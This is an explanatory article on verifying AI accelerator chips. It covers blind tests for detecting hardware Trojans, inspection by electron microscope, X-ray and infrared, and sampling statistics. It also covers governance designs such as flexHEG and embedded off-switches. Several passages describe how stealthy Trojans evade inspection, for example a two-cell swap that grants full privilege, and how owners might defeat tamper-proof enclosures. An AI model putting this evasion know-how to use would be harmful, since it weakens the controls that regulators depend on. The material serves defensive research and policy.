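Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which a red team made changes and a blue team looked for them. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead. The blue team faced the same task as if a foundry had tampered with the chips, because the chips and layouts differed in a few places unknown to the team.

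The changes involved standard cells, the small ready-made circuits, such as logic gates, that design software arranges in rows. Each layout received ten changes at random positions. Four simulated logic added where there should be only filler cells, which occupy gaps and do nothing. The other six simulated swapping one working cell for another of the same size. In total, 40 of 3,410,580 cells differed, or about one in 85,000.

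The blue team worked in four steps:

1. They milled and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, which contains the cells.
2. They photographed this layer with a scanning electron microscope and joined the overlapping images.
3. They lined the result up with the layout and cut out a picture of every cell.
4. Their software searched the filler areas for signs of logic, and compared each working cell with a reference picture of the same type.

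| Process | Cells | Added cells found | Swapped cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The researchers found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three they missed were swapped cells in the 28-nanometre chip. Added cells are easier to find than swapped ones because working cells contain vias, vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, and filler cells don't. There were 517 false alarms, which is few among 3.4 million cells, but a person has to look at each one. Dust or debris affected 161 cells. On the 28-nanometre chip, a single hair can hide a whole row of cells. The researchers expected better results from a clean room and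 a microscope built for photographing chips.

The software needed two to five hours per chip, so a university laboratory could check a small chip in a few days. This is much better than the Defense Science Board's warning suggested. But the blue team examined only the lowest layer and would have missed a change to the wiring above it. The test also chose cells at random, which an attacker wouldn't do.

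### Cells that look alike

In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026), Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reexamined the same images to find out whether better ones would have solved the 28-nanometre problem. They combined images of up to 50 copies of each cell type to remove dust and noise, and recorded the positions of the vias. They then compared each cell type with every other type that had the same width but a different function.

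The method found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. False alarms for swapped cells at 28 nanometres fell from 343 to 91. At 65 nanometres they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias.

More seriously, the comparison showed that some cells with different functions had identical via patterns. There were five such pairs in the 28-nanometre library and one each in the 90- and 40-nanometre libraries. In nearly all the pairs, one cell outputs 1 where the other outputs 0. Sharper pictures of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the cells in a pair. The red team's random swaps had evidently not included any of these pairs.

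Dorschel and colleagues made a layout of Ibex, the open processor core that OpenTitan uses, to see what an attacker could do with hidden changes. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometre version, with no new wiring, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged, which would let ordinary software read secret keys or bypass secure boot. They didn't manufacture the altered chip. Because this Trojan was always active, a test that tried to read protected memory would have exposed it. A Trojan that waited for a secret trigger would need many more cells.

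A designer can leave out the nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs, so that any in the finished chip will stand out. In the 28-nanometre test design, this increased the area by 0.013% and worsened speed and power use by less than 0.05%. These effects are small enough that a regulator could reasonably require the change for any root of trust that inspectors are supposed to check. Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to be more common on newer processes, but this is an educated guess because they studied only one library at each size.

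### Changes in doping and analog Trojans

Some Trojans leave the shape and position of every cell unchanged. Chipmakers dope silicon with traces of other elements so that some regions conduct with negative charges and others with positive ones. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) showed that swapping the two kinds of doping in a few transistors can permanently fix a gate's output at 1, while all the metal wiring looks normal.

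They applied the idea to a random number generator based on one of Intel's designs. An attacker who knew about the change could guess its output far more easily, yet the generator still passed its built-in self-test and NIST's statistical tests. The blue team's method compares visible shapes, so it would presumably have missed this change too.

A year later, *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that an electron microscope can reveal doping after all. The researchers removed the layers of a test chip down to the metal contacts that touch the transistors. Contacts above differently doped regions differed in brightness, and the researchers could distinguish all four possible combinations. But photographing this layer can take up to 16 times as many images as a metal layer, so a laboratory would probably look for doping changes only in the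 most sensitive circuits.

Analog Trojans exploit the physical behaviour of a circuit instead of its digital logic. Researchers at the University of Michigan described the best-known one, A2, in 2016. In A2, a tiny capacitor collects a little charge each time a nearby wire switches, and the charge leaks away in normal use. If the wire switches often enough in a short time, the capacitor fills and triggers the attack. Ordinary tests are unlikely to produce that pattern by accident.

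A2 does need extra parts, so a detailed enough comparison with the layout could show it. But the parts take up about as much room as a single gate, and Dorschel and colleagues cite A2 as an example of how small and localised a Trojan can be. *T-TER* (2019) proposes defending against such Trojans at the design stage by surrounding security-critical wires with guard wires. Anyone attaching a Trojan would have to cut or move a guard wire, and inspectors would know where to look. Nobody appears to have published a blind test of how reliably imaging finds analog Trojans.

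### X-rays and infrared light

An electron microscope images only the surface, so checking a chip's wiring with one means removing the layers one by one. X-ray ptychography can record all the layers at once. A narrow X-ray beam scans overlapping spots on the sample, and a computer reconstructs a three-dimensional image from the way the X-rays scatter. In 2024 Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* announced a resolution of 4 nanometres. Shortly before, the method's best resolution was about 15 nanometres, which Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* called too coarse for the transistors in modern chips.

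The sample came from a commercial AMD processor made on a 7-nanometre process, so it was much closer to an AI chip than anything in the blue team's test. But it was a fragment less than 5 micrometres across, according to eeNews Europe's *4nm 3D chip X-ray sets world record*. Cutting out the fragment destroys the processor, even though the X-rays leave the fragment intact.

Fattaruso reported in the Physics Today article that data collection took 40 hours and that an upgrade to the institute's X-ray source could in theory cut this to one. A round fragment 5 micrometres across has an area of about 20 square micrometres, so an 800-square-millimetre chip would yield around 40 million of them. Imaging them all at an hour each would take more than 4,600 years. The X-ray source is also the size of a building, and there are few like it. For now, the method is best suited to closely examining spots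 that a cheaper method has flagged.

Inspecting a chip with infrared light is much cheaper and leaves the chip in working order. In *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), hardware designer Andrew Huang shines an infrared lamp at the back of a chip that is already soldered to its circuit board and photographs the circuits through the silicon. This works because silicon becomes transparent at wavelengths slightly above 1,000 nanometres, which an ordinary digital camera can still detect with its infrared filter removed.

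The camera can resolve details down to about one micrometre. A typical logic gate on a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, so the images show blocks of memory and the general texture of the logic but not individual gates. They also don't show doping changes.

Huang therefore suggests combining the photographs with self-tests. A Trojan might defeat a self-test by supplying the expected answers, but designers can make the test depend on so much of the chip's internal state that faking it would take enough extra circuitry to show up in the photographs. The photographs would then rule out that extra circuitry, and the self-test would check the gates. His estimate of how much extra circuitry the photographs would reveal is rough, and nobody seems to have tried the combination against a determined red team.

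Huang has also released the Baochip-1x, a chip meant for this kind of inspection. CNX Software's *Dabao board features open-source hardware Baochip-1x RISC-V MCU (Crowdfunding)* (2026) describes almost everything about it as open source, and buyers can examine it at home with a slightly modified microscope camera and an LED lamp. Huang reports on his blog, bunnie studios, that the number of memory blocks visible in infrared matches the number in the public source. That rules out a hidden extra block that could store stolen keys. He also considers whether an attacker could build a few bytes of memory in a way that would be much harder to spot.

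### The size of an AI chip

The smallest process covered by the published blind tests is 28 nanometres, several generations older than those used for leading accelerators. No comparable test on a chip made at 7 nanometres or below appears to have been published by late 2026. Laboratories can strip large areas of 10-nanometre chips, but the amount of image data grows quickly as features shrink. Images of a single layer can take about 5 gigabytes for a 130-nanometre chip and more than a terabyte for a 14-nanometre one.

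Puschner and colleagues took about 36 hours to photograph 0.962 square millimetres of the 28-nanometre chip. At the same speed, an 800-square-millimetre accelerator would take

(800 ÷ 0.962) × 36 hours ≈ 30,000 hours, or about 3.4 years

on one microscope. Smaller features would need sharper images and more of them. Several fast microscopes could shorten the work, but people would still have to review the false alarms. At the 28-nanometre rate of 360 in 1.47 million, a chip with 10 billion cells would produce about 2.5 million of them.

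Inspecting only the root of trust is more realistic. Caliptra probably takes up less than one square millimetre, so photographing its lowest layer at that speed would take a day or two. This could show whether the signature check and key storage match their layout. It would not cover the rest of the accelerator, where a Trojan could interfere with the root of trust.

Some of the newest processes also run power wiring across the back of the chip. Metal blocks infrared light, so Huang's camera could not photograph the cells through it. A laboratory would have to remove the wiring first.

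### A layout that both sides can trust

Every comparison with a layout assumes that the layout is clean. The blue team could assume this because Moos had designed the chips, and Dorschel and colleagues also limit their study to tampering after a design is finished. But a foreign owner of an AI chip may suspect the designer most of all. If the vendor or its design software put a Trojan in the layout, the foundry would reproduce it and the finished chip would match the layout.

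Someone has to check that the layout matches the RTL that reviewers have read. Design tools can prove that a netlist performs the same logic as the RTL, and that a layout contains the same gates and connections as the netlist. Outsiders could repeat both checks if they had all these files and a description of the foundry's cells, but even OpenTitan's partners don't publish the layout of the production chip.

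The blue team's public files suggest a partial solution. Puschner, Moos and colleagues report in *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs* that the public layouts contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label shared by all cells of the same type. Other researchers, including Dorschel's group, have used this reduced version to look for swapped cells. An AI chip vendor could publish something similar without exposing the internal design of the foundry's cells. Outsiders could then check a chip against the outlines, though the labels wouldn't show what any cell does. A laboratory that both sides accepted could hold the full layout and privately confirm that it matched the RTL.

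Even with a good layout, inspectors need to know what each type of cell should look like. The blue team took its reference pictures from the chip under test. This works well if the foundry altered only a few copies of a cell, but if it altered every copy, they would all match and the change would go unnoticed. To catch such a change, inspectors would need the foundry's own cell drawings, or pictures from a chip they had other reasons to trust.

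Inspectors can compare two chips with each other without having the layout. Suppose laboratories in Washington and Beijing each open a chip of the same model and exchange images. If the images match, neither country has received a special version with visibly different circuits. Both chips could still contain the same Trojan, just as two matching firmware hashes could belong to the same bad release.

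### How many chips to open

Because opening a chip destroys it, inspectors can check only a sample. If a share p of all chips is altered and inspectors choose n of them at random, their chance of choosing at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one altered chip. If alterations are rarer, a sample of that size is much less likely to include one.

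| Share of chips altered | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | Over 99.99% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | About 300,000 |

If an accelerator cost $30,000, destroying a sample of 300 would cost $9 million, which a government or a very large cloud company could afford. Destroying a sample of 300,000 would cost $9 billion and, for most chip models, use up a large part of production.

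These figures also assume that the laboratory always recognises an altered chip when it opens one. If it recognised only half of them, the 95% chance with 300 chips would fall to

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.5)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

and inspectors would need about 600 chips to restore it. Even this is optimistic if all the altered chips contain the same change. A laboratory that can't see a swap between two identical-looking cells will miss it in every chip, however many it opens.

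How rare an altered chip can be depends on how the attacker makes the change. A Trojan in the main set of masks would be in every chip, so opening a few would be enough to find it. To alter only some wafers, a foundry would need at least one extra mask, and each wafer holds roughly 60 chips of the largest size. An attacker who wanted to alter one chip in 100,000 would more likely swap it during packaging or delivery.

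Where inspectors take the sample also matters. Suppose a vendor makes 5 million chips and sends 1,000 altered ones to a single customer. A random sample of 300 from the whole production would have about a 6% chance of including an altered chip. The customer could find the change by opening one chip from its own delivery, provided the laboratory could detect it. Each large owner should therefore sample the chips it receives, and choose the samples itself, because a vendor could leave out the altered chips.

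### The chips that stay in use

If inspectors find no alterations in 300 randomly chosen chips, they can say with about 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the chips are altered, assuming they would have recognised an alteration. In a fleet of 100,000, nearly 1,000 chips could still be altered, and the result doesn't show that any particular uninspected chip is unaltered.

Whether that is good enough depends on what the parties fear. A regulator could probably tolerate 1,000 accelerators that fail to count their work among 100,000 that do. An owner who fears a kill switch could replace 1,000 disabled chips, though a large training run might stop until somebody found them. The result is much less reassuring if one altered chip can do great damage, for instance by leaking the secret parts of an AI model stored on it.

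Inspectors can learn a little more about the surviving chips by measuring things such as power use. They could record how the sampled chips behave before opening them and, if those chips prove clean, use the recordings as a standard for the rest. But Becker and colleagues report that such comparisons typically miss Trojans more than three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the whole design. For an accelerator with 320 billion transistors, even the better figure means

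320 billion ÷ 10,000 = 32 million transistors,

which is nearly the size of the whole Caliptra block with its memory. Measuring one part of the chip at a time would improve the odds, but a change of two cells would still be far too small to notice.

The inspected chip must also be the one that ends up in the server. Huang points out that many strangers handle a chip sent away for X-rays before it comes back, and any of them could swap it. Infrared inspection avoids this because owners can photograph the chip where it is installed, though with an accelerator they would first have to remove the cooling equipment.

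Huang designed his method for people who keep their own keys and trust no third party, least of all the vendor. Governance chips also have to resist tampering by their owners, but an opaque, tamper-resistant cover would block the owner's camera. The vendor could let the owner photograph each chip before fitting the cover, with both sides present until it was sealed. The owner would then have to break the seal to look again, which the regulator would have good reason to treat as a sign of tampering.

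## Proposals for AI chip controls that rival states could both trust

The hardware on sale today can't satisfy both an owner who wants to photograph a chip and a regulator who wants to seal it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, proposes a design called flexHEG that is meant to satisfy both. The researchers doubt that rival states would ever agree on an inspector with enough access and authority, so they propose an open device beside each AI chip to do most of the inspector's job.

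### A processor on the chip's data path

FlexHEG adds a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer with a public design, checks what the chip is doing. The enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor, and detects attempts to open it.

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering volume of the same series, Petrie and Aarne (2025) favour putting the guarantee processor on the path that data takes in and out of the accelerator, an arrangement they call an interlock. The network card, which connects the accelerator to the rest of the data centre, is a convenient place for the processor. Companies other than the accelerator's designer can replace this card, as Amazon does in its Nvidia servers.

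Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation. The interlocks would work roughly as follows:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its own accelerator performs.
2. When the accelerator sends a result to another chip, the interlock encrypts it for that chip and attaches the count.
3. The receiving chip's guarantee processor adds the count to its own list.
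4. When training ends, the company gets a signed statement that the total was below the limit. It doesn't have to reveal the model or the exact total.

The list needs a separate entry for each chip. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000, although the two chips had performed only 3,000. With separate entries, A keeps the highest figure it has received for each chip and gets the right total. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators normally exchange.

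The interlock avoids Caliptra's reliance on closed firmware for most of its hashes, because it observes the traffic itself and can treat the accelerator largely as a black box. It could also ease an owner's fear of a hidden tracker, because the tracker's messages would have to pass through a device whose code the owner had read. But it wouldn't stop a dormant shutdown function from being triggered, since the trigger could arrive inside ordinary data.

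A network card also handles only the traffic that leaves a group of directly connected accelerators, and Nvidia's NVL72 system connects 72 of them. To cover traffic within the group, the interlock would have to be much closer to each chip, where data moves faster and outside engineers need the chip designer's help.

### Who approves the rules

The guarantee processor can produce evidence only, or it can also block work that breaks a set of rules. Petrie and colleagues leave open who may change these rules.

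| Who can change the rules | What this arrangement suits |
| --- | --- |
| The chip's owner | Proving claims to others by choice |
| Nobody for a fixed period, once the owner has committed | A promise to a rival who makes the same promise |
| One government | Domestic regulation or export controls |
| A quorum of states | A treaty |

Under a quorum rule, the device would accept an update only if enough of the listed parties had signed it, as in the three-of-five scheme for signing firmware. Small changes could need fewer signatures than large ones. If owners had to install updates, the guarantee processor could stop the accelerator when its firmware was more than, say, three months old.

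David Dalrymple, one of the report's four authors, devised the original concept, which was more ambitious. Chips would enforce the rules without reporting their location or activity to any authority, and the rules would prevent later updates from adding such reporting. He and his co-authors now consider this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip can't detect whether its user has malicious intent. To restrict future updates, somebody would have to define "backdoor" and "phoning home" precisely enough for a program to recognise them, and put that program in firmware that nobody could correct.

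They do keep a weaker protection for owners, a baseline set of rules that would always allow some kinds of work, such as running small clusters or approved models. A government that refused to renew a licence could then slow down a foreign data centre but not idle it. A loophole in the baseline would be very hard to close, though, because owners who benefited from it could refuse the fix.

### Why publication isn't enough

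The proposal requires the whole device to be open source and auditable, because each state must be able to check that its rivals haven't added a way to spy on its chips, switch them off or cheat. The guarantee processor is separate from the accelerator and fairly simple, so it could be published without exposing the accelerator's trade secrets.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) don't expect existing commercial security blocks to be good enough, because chip companies design them for lower stakes and rush to release them before competitors. An open project such as OpenTitan or Caliptra would be a better start. But they also note that people have suspected the NSA of weakening even public standards, namely the DES cipher and the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator.

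Anyone could read the DES and Dual_EC_DRBG standards, but readers couldn't tell from the text why the designers had chosen particular numbers. The unexplained choices in DES later proved to strengthen it against differential cryptanalysis, while many cryptographers now believe that Dual_EC_DRBG contained a backdoor.

Aarne and Petrie recommend joint design, in which engineers from rival states justify each choice to one another as they make it. This would make a backdoor much harder to add, because the engineer adding it would have to defend that choice against an alternative that worked equally well. They think joint design matters most for the enclosure. Mathematicians can prove properties of a processor's logic, but nobody has an equivalent method for proving that an enclosure will detect every attack with a drill or laser.

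If the states couldn't work together even on this, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would stop when the two disagreed. This would make cheating harder but sabotage easier, as with security chips made by rival countries. The circuit that compares the two processors' outputs would also need protection, perhaps by placing it inside two nested enclosures, one made by each bloc.

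Alternatively, each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's chips. American engineers would have a strong incentive to make a box that Chinese owners couldn't open, and vice versa. This arrangement wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it could add a deliberate flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

Production would also need protection from tampering. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending finished processors to testing laboratories at random, and giving each customer a random selection of devices so that nobody could direct an altered batch to a chosen buyer. Laboratories would test about one device in 1,000 thoroughly. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the chance of at least one reaching the laboratory would be

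1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With only ten altered devices, it would be 1%. Ten devices wouldn't be much use for secretly training a large model, but the same report warns that a thief might need just one compromised device to copy an existing model.

### What existed in April 2025

| Part | State when the reports appeared |
| --- | --- |
| Signed firmware, attestation and confidential computing on GPUs | On sale, though Nvidia didn't claim that its version resisted sophisticated physical attacks |
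| Open security processors | OpenTitan and Caliptra, as possible starting points |
| Enclosures that respond to tampering | On sale for small cryptographic devices |
| Checking an accelerator's work through its power use | Prototype |
| Testing a model while hiding both the model and the test | Prototype on existing confidential-computing hardware |
| Interlock, and an enclosure for large accelerators | Specified only |
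| Counting operations across many chips | Specified only |
| Updates approved by several states | Specified, with sample code |

The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. A Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat through a boundary that is supposed to keep tools out. Large clusters also break down often. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused most of the unplanned interruptions. If technicians are not allowed to open an enclosure, one faulty part inside it can put several working accelerators out of use.

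The engineering volume also concedes that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open research problem. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is feasible but expect early ones to be less secure. Their fallback is an enclosure that merely shows signs of tampering, supported by cameras, seals and inspections. That could be enough for a treaty whose members wanted to avoid being caught, but it couldn't stop a state from breaking the treaty openly.

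### Open roots of trust with human inspectors

Shavit made a more modest case for openness in 2023. The training logs he proposed would be worthless if a state could disable the logging without leaving traces, and he considered supply-chain attacks too large a problem for his paper to solve. As a useful step, he recommended that AI chips use open roots of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra, so that suspicious governments could confirm that the designs contained no backdoors. This is reasonable for the published RTL and firmware but too optimistic for finished silicon, because inspectors can check little of an advanced chip.

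His scheme requires less of the chip than flexHEG does, because inspectors would check a random sample of chips for tampering. He assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. To have a 90% chance of detecting a training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The open root of trust would make each inspection more informative, while inspections would partly compensate for the limits of what a public design can prove.

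### Off-switches throughout the chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building the control into the accelerator itself. An attacker who finds a way past one central licence check has defeated the whole control, so this design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each one controls something the chip needs, such as a switch that routes data:

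1. When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero and keeps its part of the chip switched off.
2. Each block generates a random number and sends it, usually through the owner, to whoever issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance, which then falls with each operation. At zero, the block stops working again.

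An expiring licence is more reliable than a remote "stop" command, because an owner can simply prevent the command from reaching the chip.

A block would take about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors,

or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. The main version contains only the issuer's public key, so an owner who took a chip apart would find no secret to copy.

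The blocks in an embedded off-switch design are unusually easy to publish, and reviewers could read the RTL for one quickly. But to trust that the control worked, they would also have to establish that no useful computation could avoid the blocks, which Petrie says requires an audit of the chip's physical layout. An accelerator's layout is among its vendor's most valuable secrets. OpenTitan and Caliptra keep the trusted part small and separate, while embedded off-switches spread it throughout the closed design.

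The paper concedes that outsiders' trust would depend on detailed investigation of the design, manufacture and key provisioning. It recommends taking apart a sample of chips, but nobody has publicly shown that this works at the newest process sizes. A smaller, practical problem is that the random numbers add up to about 10 kilobytes per request, and the owner of an isolated data centre might fear that they contained stolen data.

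A foreign owner could reasonably call a licence requirement a kill switch built into thousands of chips. Requiring several governments to sign each licence would reduce the danger of one government shutting down another's chips. But if the signers lost all their keys, the chips would stop working permanently.

### Equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads

Arms-control researchers have worked on a very similar problem since the early 1990s. If two countries agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector must confirm that each object is a real warhead and not a dummy. The object's gamma rays would show this, but they would also reveal secrets about how it was built. The inspector therefore needs an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, analyses it internally and displays only "pass" or "fail".

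*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) explains why it is hard to make a warhead-measuring device that both the host country and the inspector trust. The host fears that the device will leak its secrets, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to pass anything. The inspector may want to take the device apart after the measurement, but by then it has processed secret information about the warhead, so the host won't want to hand it over. After almost thirty years of research, no device had won acceptance from both sides.

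With AI chips, the owner is in the host's position, with models and data to protect, and the regulator is in the inspector's.

*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* explains that past treaties between Washington and Moscow focused on missiles and bombers, partly because inspectors couldn't verify that warheads had been dismantled without risking a leak of their designs. An AI treaty could similarly count chips and data centres instead of examining what they compute. This would be easier to agree on, but inspectors couldn't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

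States have tried joint design with some success. Britain and Norway, which began working together in 2007, were the first nuclear-armed and non-nuclear-armed states to develop an information barrier together. They built two prototypes and published the software and circuit diagrams. The first prototype detected cobalt-60, a substitute for the radioactive material in a warhead, and the second was designed to measure the ratio of two plutonium isotopes. The second still relied on a modern commercial microcontroller that neither government had designed.

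Some information barriers compare each warhead with a reference warhead, and the host could cheat by supplying a fake reference. Kütt and Glaser describe choosing the reference at random, while the inspector watches, from the missiles or aircraft that carry the weapons. A host is unlikely to have put fakes on missiles it might need to use.

The same idea could apply to the equipment. Suppose the host supplies ten identical devices, and the inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine home to examine. A host who had rigged one device would have a 90% chance of being caught. If the host had rigged two or more, the inspector would always take at least one of them home. This assumes that the inspector's laboratory can recognise a rigged device, which is far easier if the device is simple.

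### A processor older than its task

Kütt and Glaser took simplicity much further by building a prototype warhead detector on an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The processor's designers couldn't have planted a function to defeat a detector that nobody would think of for decades. The processor also has too little computing power to hide much software.

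The 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and hobbyists have photographed the chip, reconstructed its complete circuit and built a working copy from individual transistors. It is made on an 8-micrometre process, so a camera that resolves one micrometre can show details that it could not show on an AI chip.

The task is simple enough for such a slow machine. The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them by energy into twelve groups and compares the result with the reference using a standard statistical test. It can detect subtle differences in two or three minutes. The argument from age applies better to the processor than to the whole device, because the device also needs newly built circuit boards to power the detector and convert its signals into numbers.

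This remedy doesn't carry over to AI accelerators, mainly because they have far more work to check. Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell chip, though they say less might do. Even with the speed of the older H100, a 192nd of the chip's work would be

1.98 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 192 ≈ 10¹³ operations per second.

A 6502 running at 1 megahertz carries out at most 500,000 instructions per second, so the job would take at least 20 million 6502 chips. Together they would have about 85 billion transistors, more than the H100.

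The accelerator also can't predate its task, because any chip fast enough to train a leading model comes from a company that knows governments want to track and restrict such chips. An information barrier operates for a few minutes while both sides watch, but a governance chip spends years in its owner's building. The owner could easily probe or alter an old processor there because its circuits are large and well understood.

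A vintage processor might still handle a small task, such as checking the signatures on a licence every few weeks. But the accelerator would have to act on the result, and both sides would still need to trust the modern circuits that enforced it.

### Whether publication helps evaders

Any information these proposals disclose to reassure a suspicious owner also shows a dishonest one how the control works. As with OpenTitan, published RTL shows an attacker which circuit to target, and published rules show which kinds of work the control will allow. How serious this is depends on what each protection needs to keep secret.

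Kerckhoffs's principle allows designers to keep keys private, as well as random choices made at the last moment. In Shavit's scheme, an owner can know exactly how the firmware copies part of a model from memory without knowing when it will next do so. The regulator loses nothing by publishing the method as long as the timing is unpredictable.

Hardware makers commonly keep the details of tamper sensors secret, because an attacker who knows where the sensors are and what they measure can plan a route around them. In April 2025, only four devices had the highest physical-security rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and Petrie and Aarne found little public information about how those devices' defences worked.

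But someone who owns many chips can also find a safe way in by experiment. If the owner of 100,000 accelerators had to destroy 50 to find it, they would lose only 0.05% of the fleet, and the method would then work on all the others. Obscurity is therefore much more useful against a thief with one chip than against a large company or a state.

The enclosure's wall could contain a conductive mesh whose electrical properties differ slightly between units, and the chip could derive its secret key from measurements of that mesh. Drilling through the wall would change the measurements and destroy the key. The general design could be public because each mesh would be unique.

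Petrie and Aarne point out several limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks, so the device might also need ordinary sensors. Once the chip has derived the key, an attacker might read it from the circuits that carry it. If the key only unlocks firmware that is the same in every chip, one leaked copy of that firmware could make all the enclosures irrelevant.

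Software meant to recognise forbidden work also depends partly on secrecy, because an owner who could read it might adjust a forbidden training run until the run passed. The engineering volume acknowledges that the software would be difficult to hide from a state, and that some agreements couldn't allow a hidden test at all.

A regulator could keep such tests outside the chip. Shavit notes that the IAEA doesn't disclose all its methods for detecting nuclear activity, and suggests that inspectors of AI training could also keep some of their checks private. The owner would have to commit to a record of the training run before knowing how inspectors would examine it. Inspectors could also apply new tests to old records, which might reveal cheating that earlier tests missed. To trust the chip, the owner needs to know what it records and sends, but not how inspectors analyse that data. An accused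 owner would eventually have to see the test to defend himself against a false result.

The best reply to the objection is that in a treaty, the state that might cheat must also trust the control. Washington can't hide a control's design from Beijing and also ask Beijing to install it. A domestic regulator, by contrast, could show the design to a few cleared reviewers and withhold it from companies. The estimates for reverse-engineering the Clipper chip suggest that secrecy wouldn't last long against a state anyway.

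The objection to publication is partly right. Publication saves smaller evaders, such as smugglers, the cost of reverse engineering, which a state could easily afford. It is also riskier after manufacture than before. Engineers can fix a ROM flaw that reviewers find during design, but nobody can repair it in chips already in use, and every owner of those chips can read about it. The designers of a governance chip should therefore publish early enough for hostile experts to spend months on the design before the foundry makes the masks.
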